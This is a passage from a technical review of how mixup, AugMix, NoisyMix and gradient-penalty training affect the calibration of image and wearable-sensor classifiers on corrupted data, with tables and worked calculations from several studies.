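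On clean images, manifold mixup has shown no consistent advantage in calibration. After 200 passes through the data, Thulasidasan and colleagues found that an 18-layer network trained with manifold mixup had an ECE of 22% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.7% for ordinary mixup. After 2,000 passes, the ECE fell to 6%. On CIFAR-10, the longer training gave a 34-layer network an excellent ECE of 0.7% but raised the 18-layer network's ECE from 4.7% to 7.7%. Photographs lack the repeating strides that can be out of step when two sensor recordings are mixed, so these results do not test the case in which mixing hidden features should help most.

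## Calibration of augmented models on corrupted data

Most of the evidence that mixup and generated images improve calibration comes from clean test images. The gains may not hold on corrupted data, because a network trained to be less confident overall will not necessarily lose more confidence when a fault makes it wrong. Several studies have tested this on images, but there is very little direct evidence for sensor signals.

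### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) wanted to make image networks robust to corruptions they had never met. Their method, described in *AugMix*, alters each training image in three steps:

1. The program applies a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. It makes two more versions with new random chains and averages all three with random weights.
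3. It blends this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

AugMix excludes noise, blur and contrast changes from its operations to follow the rule against training on the test corruptions. Unlike mixup, it blends versions of a single image, so the label stays the same.

AugMix also adds a consistency loss. The program makes two blended versions of each image and compares the network's probabilities for them with those for the original. If the three sets of probabilities are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and $M$ is their average, the added loss is proportional to

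$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is zero when the three predictions agree. It does not directly reward caution, since three identical predictions at a confidence of 0.99 also agree.

The table gives average results for four architectures on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, in percent. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives large gaps more weight than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE computed with the same bins.

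| Training | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix more than halved both the error rate and the calibration error on corrupted images. The higher accuracy probably explains part of the calibration gain, because a network that is wrong on 12.5% of images has less room to be overconfident than one that is wrong on 29%.

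Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts of AugMix separately on a wide ResNet. Random chains alone lowered its error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%, which the researchers think may be due to manifold intrusion. These figures measure only error, so they do not show which part improved calibration.

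### Different results on two datasets

A 2022 comparison of training methods found that the effect of augmentation on calibration can differ between datasets. The researchers trained a wide ResNet and a ResNet-50, fitted a temperature for each network on clean held-out images, and measured calibration on corrupted ones. The table gives, in percent, a version of ECE that uses groups of equal size. "Clean plus mixed" is a variant of mixup that adds the loss on a mixed batch to the usual loss on the clean batch.

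| Training | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.62 | 9.94 | 12.29 | 19.76 |
| Mixup | 7.93 | 10.45 | 10.75 | 12.63 |
| Clean plus mixed | 9.08 | 7.93 | 11.37 | 11.47 |
| AugMix | 4.56 | 12.15 | – | – |
| Ensemble of five | 10.31 | 12.36 | 12.68 | 12.36 |

With the wide ResNet, mixup cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C by more than a third but slightly raised it on CIFAR-100-C. AugMix had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10-C and nearly the highest on CIFAR-100-C. The researchers had to train AugMix with its own recipe because it did not reach competitive accuracy with theirs, so the recipe may account for some of the difference.

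Only the clean-plus-mixed variant beat ordinary training in all four columns. It uses an $\alpha$ of 10 or 20, so most of its mixed images are close to equal blends. Training still includes every clean image with its original hard label, which may prevent the loss of confidence on clean data that strong mixing usually causes.

### Strong mixing and underconfidence

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) is a stronger method that combines several of these ideas. It mixes pairs of images or their hidden features, adds noise to the result, includes AugMix versions of the images in training, and penalises the network if its predictions differ between mixtures of original images and mixtures of altered ones.

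NoisyMix raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100-C from 48.4% to 71.0%, compared with 64.6% for AugMix. Part of its advantage comes from training with noise, because some of the test corruptions are also noise. On ImageNet-C, NoisyMix beat AugMix by 4.0 percentage points over all corruptions but by only 1.9 points when the noise corruptions were left out.

Erichson and colleagues describe NoisyMix's probabilities as well calibrated, based on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, origami and other artistic versions of objects. Hu and colleagues got a very different result on corrupted photographs. The table shows their results for an 18-layer ResNet, in percent, at the mixing strengths that the methods' inventors recommend.

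| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 3.3 | 75.5 | 17.6 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 14.0 | 79.3 | 12.4 |
| Mixup with added term | 96.0 | 7.5 | 80.8 | 7.3 |
| NoisyMix | 95.6 | 20.2 | 91.5 | 20.8 |
| NoisyMix with added term | 95.7 | 8.5 | 91.7 | 7.8 |

NoisyMix was 16 points more accurate than ordinary training on corrupted images, but its ECE was higher, at 20.8. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the NoisyMix network was overconfident or underconfident, but it must have been mostly underconfident. It was wrong on 8.5% of the corrupted images, so overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 points of the ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least the other 12.3.

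If NoisyMix was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 75.4% on clean images and 70.7% on corrupted ones. Confidence would then have fallen by about the right amount under corruption, 4.7 points against a 4.2-point fall in accuracy, but the network would have been about 20 points underconfident on both sets of images. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, might correct most of that underconfidence. Hu and colleagues do not compare their method with temperature scaling.

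### How the added term works

Their method adds a penalty on the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes when the input changes. For $n$ training examples with losses $\ell_i$, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x \ell_i\|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

where $\nabla_x \ell_i$ is the slope with respect to the input, $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q$ sets how much the steepest slopes count. If a small disturbance moves an input by at most $\rho$, it can raise that example's loss by at most about $\rho$ times the slope. Adding the penalty is therefore an approximate way of training on the worst small disturbance of the data.

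A penalty on slopes might seem likely to make the network even more cautious, but it can do the opposite. Take the earlier classifier with one input number and suppose its margin is $kx$. For a clean reading at $x = 1$, the slope of the loss has size

$$\frac{k}{1 + e^k}$$

The penalty is 0.24 at a margin of 2 and only 0.07 at a margin of 4, because the loss is almost flat once the network is confidently right. Above a margin of about 1.3, the penalty favours larger margins and therefore higher confidence. For a mixed example, the slope of the loss is zero when the predicted probability equals the label. This may explain why the penalty reduces underconfidence, though Hu and colleagues do not test the mechanism.

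The term lowered ECE on corrupted images for all three mixing methods tested, on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. It also lowered ECE with a wide ResNet. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 7.0% and 7.9% as the penalty strength $\rho$ varied fifty-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.005. These differences are too small to interpret, because all runs used a single random seed and two experiments with the same nominal settings on different hardware gave 7.6% and 10.7%. The drop in ECE from about 21% is much larger than this variation.

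Hu and colleagues also varied the mixing strength, keeping $\rho$ at 0.0001. The table gives their NoisyMix results in percent. The accuracies are for training without the added term.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE | ECE with term | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | ECE | ECE with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.5 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 91.3 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
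| 0.6 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 4.5 | 70.2 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 91.5 | 21.2 | 10.7 | 71.3 | 21.7 | 14.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, the strongest mixing was 2.2 points more accurate than the weakest but had five times the ECE. On CIFAR-10-C, the strongest mixing was no more accurate than the weakest. Weak mixing without the extra penalty was as accurate as strong mixing with it and had less than half the ECE. An engineer should therefore try a smaller $\alpha$ before adding a penalty that slows every training step.

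The term did not always help. With plain mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$, it lowered ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 3.5% to 1.4% but raised it on corrupted ones from 8.5% to 10.7%. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with a smaller rise. These results are consistent with the term raising confidence on both clean and corrupted images, which helps an underconfident network but harms an overconfident one.

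### Uniform caution

A method that lowers confidence on all inputs can reduce calibration error on corrupted data without detecting the corruption. An ordinary network is usually overconfident on corrupted inputs, so lowering its confidence moves it toward its accuracy.

The invented example below compares three networks with the same accuracy. For simplicity, each network gives the same confidence to every window at a given severity, so the ECE at that severity is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

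| Severity | Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, uniformly cautious | Confidence, responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Medium | 75% | 93% | 75% | 78% |
| Strong | 60% | 91% | 75% | 66% |
| **Average ECE** | | **18%** | **10%** | **3%** |

The uniformly cautious network has a much lower average ECE than the ordinary one, although its confidence never changes. If the tester pools all the windows before computing ECE, the cautious network looks perfectly calibrated, because its overall accuracy is exactly 75%, the same as its confidence.

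That network would be useless for deciding which windows to discard, because a threshold of 0.8 rejects them all and one of 0.7 accepts them all. With the responsive network, a threshold of 0.7 rejects only the strongly corrupted windows, which lowers the error rate among the accepted ones from 25% to 17.5%, assuming equal numbers of windows at each severity.

The network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with mixup may have been as confident on corrupted images as on clean ones. Mixup halved the RMS calibration error on corrupted images, from 23.0% to 11.4%, but more than doubled it on clean ones. Accuracy was 94.8% on clean images and 76.5% on corrupted ones, so a network with a mean confidence of 84% on both would be about 11 points underconfident on the clean images and 8 points overconfident on the corrupted ones. Both gaps are small enough to fit the published errors, so the figures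 are compatible with a network whose confidence does not respond to corruption, but they do not prove it.

AugMix had a low calibration error on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This is limited evidence that its confidence adjusts to corruption, because its accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 87.5%, and a constant confidence of 91% would have stayed within 4 points of both. ImageNet-C is a harder test because accuracy falls much further. Hendrycks and colleagues found that calibration error on ImageNet-C stayed very steady as severity increased when they used AugMix and ensembles. With a constant confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have changed by one point for every point of accuracy lost, so confidence must have fallen along with accuracy.

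A tester can check whether augmentation lowers confidence uniformly by plotting mean confidence and accuracy separately at each corruption severity. As a control, the tester can adjust the ordinary network's temperature until its mean confidence on clean data matches that of the augmented network. If the two networks then have similar calibration on corrupted data, augmentation has improved calibration little beyond what temperature scaling could achieve.

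### Mixup on sensor signals

Studies of mixup on sensor data have mostly measured accuracy. In *Empirical Study of Mix-based Data Augmentation Methods in Physiological Time Series Data*, Guo, Yang and Sano (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet on six datasets of heart, brain and movement signals. They compared mixup with manifold mixup and with cutmix, which replaces a stretch of one signal with the same stretch of another and mixes the labels. Jitter, a more traditional method, adds random noise and keeps the label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

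| Dataset | Signal | No augmentation | Mixup | Cutmix | Manifold mixup | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Heart | 77.9 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| Apnea-ECG | Heart | 78.1 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| Sleep-EDF | Brain | 83.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| MMIDB | Brain | 78.6 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 79.1 |
| PAMAP2 | Movement | 93.6 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 93.9 | 86.9 |
| UCI HAR | Movement | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

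The mixing methods usually raised accuracy by one or two points. The largest loss was on Apnea-ECG, where mixup lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Each example in that dataset is a minute of heartbeats recorded during sleep, and the network classifies whether the person's breathing was disturbed. Averaging two recordings lays one series of beats over another, which could hide changes in rhythm. Manifold mixup avoids blending the raw signals and was 5 points more accurate.

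On the two movement datasets, however, mixing the raw signals worked better than mixing hidden features. So the risk that two walking windows cancel each other out did not outweigh the benefits of mixup there, at least for accuracy.

Jitter lowered accuracy by about 5 to 7 points on the movement datasets, but all the test signals were clean. Jitter is meant to prepare a network for noise, so it may still be a good choice for a noisy device. A test with corrupted signals could reverse the ranking.

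In *Attend And Discriminate*, Abedin, Ehsanpour and colleagues also found that mixup improved activity recognition from wearable sensors. Adding it to an existing network raised macro F1 on the Opportunity dataset from 67.2% to 70.7%. They used an $\alpha$ of 0.8, a value that made several image networks clearly underconfident on clean data. Their network could also have become underconfident, but the F1 results would not show this because F1 does not measure calibration.

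### Calibration methods for wearable sensors

In *Confidence-Calibrated Human Activity Recognition*, Roy, Girdzijauskas and Socolovschi (2021) improved the calibration of wearable classifiers without mixup. They trained an ensemble in which each network receives windows of a different length, since a short window may suit ironing, while walking or running may need one that covers a full stride or two. Averaging the networks' probabilities lowered ECE by at least 40% for three architectures on four activity datasets. Ensembles can therefore improve the calibration of sensor networks as well as image networks, but this result does not show how the probabilities change when a sensor becomes noisy or drifts.

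In *UAC*, Al Haddad, Wang and Mielle (2025) tested their classifiers on people who were not in the training data, which is a natural kind of distribution shift. Their network predicts an uncertainty along with its class scores. They draw 100 random sets of scores, spread according to that uncertainty, and average the resulting probabilities. They then combine the predictions for several windows of the same gesture, giving less weight to windows whose probabilities are spread over many classes.

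The table gives their results for new people. The WISDM and Samosa data come from watches, and the USC-HAD data come from a sensor on the hip. The Bayesian method treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain.

| Method | WISDM accuracy | WISDM ECE | Samosa accuracy | Samosa ECE | USC-HAD accuracy | USC-HAD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.157 | 0.47 | 0.138 | 0.73 | 0.126 |
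| Bayesian last layer | 0.64 | 0.544 | 0.47 | 0.408 | 0.74 | 0.585 |
| UAC | 0.75 | 0.103 | 0.51 | 0.063 | 0.77 | 0.090 |

UAC had the best accuracy and ECE on all three datasets. Still, part of the comparison may reflect how the program combines windows. The published formula for $K$ windows with probabilities $p_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i\,p_i, \qquad W_i = 1 - \frac{H_i}{\log C}$$

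where $C$ is the number of classes and $H_i$ is the entropy of window $i$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The formula divides by the number of windows and not by the sum of the weights, so the results do not add up to 1.

Suppose that in each of two windows, the network gives walking a probability of 0.8 and the other two activities 0.1 each. Each weight is then 0.42, so the combined value for walking is only 0.33, although the windows agree. If the program follows the printed formula, it lowers confidence even when the evidence is clear, and it lowers it most for methods with spread-out probabilities. That could help to explain the Bayesian method's very high ECE, which is about twice the error rate on USC-HAD and so must come mostly from underconfidence. All the methods in the table combined the windows this way. Dividing by the sum of the weights would make the comparison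 fairer.

### Radar with wearable supervision

In their radar study *Multi-Objective Evaluation of Wearable-Assisted Radar-Only Rehabilitation Monitoring*, Shibu, Sadegh-Zadeh and Jarchi (2026) come closer to combining the necessary tests by treating clean accuracy, corruption robustness and calibration as separate objectives. They argue that improving one can harm another. For example, an update that makes a network more robust may change its calibration.

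The task is to recognise ten rehabilitation exercises from radar, using recordings of 20 healthy people. During training, a second network that also receives data from wearable sensors guides the radar network, but the finished device uses radar alone. Shibu and colleagues then trained the radar network further on corrupted radar signals, with a penalty for moving too far from the original network. In the final version, they used a check on validation data to choose between the new network and the original.

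| Comparison | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation, four test people | 0.533 | 0.695 | 0.161 |
| Repeated evaluation of the saved networks | 0.537 | 0.637 | 0.100 |
| 25 retrained networks, with the validation check | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.007 |

All of these scores are for corrupted signals. The gain shrank as the test became more thorough. The second row uses 11 corrupted conditions, each with five random versions, but still only four test people. Its p-value was 0.125, the smallest this kind of significance test can give with four people. Swapping or keeping the two networks' results for each person gives 16 possible arrangements, and even if the new network were better for everyone, two of the 16 would be equally extreme.

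In the third row, the check kept the new network in only 5 of 25 cases. If the other 20 contributed no change, those five gained about 0.04 on average. Training on corrupted signals therefore helped for some groups of people, but the large gain in the first evaluation did not carry over to new groups. A calibration comparison would need as many groups, since a gain in ECE could also shrink on new ones.

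### The missing sensor test

Published sensor studies each address only part of the question of how augmentation affects calibration on corrupted data. The two mixup studies measured neither calibration nor performance on corrupted signals. Al Haddad and colleagues measured calibration under a change of people, not signal corruption. The radar study evaluated both corruption robustness and calibration, but its main results under corruption are F1 scores. The earlier studies of overlapping detector pulses and atrial fibrillation measured calibration on corrupted signals, but neither compared networks trained with and without augmentation.

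No study has yet directly compared the calibration of neural networks trained on sensor data with and without augmentation at increasing levels of corruption. So far, the claim that mixup or corrupted training copies keep a sensor classifier calibrated under faults rests on image results, which differ even between two similar sets of photographs.

The comparison would take little extra work for researchers who already have suitable networks. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, could use the probabilities behind their F1 scores for vehicle signals, with no further training.
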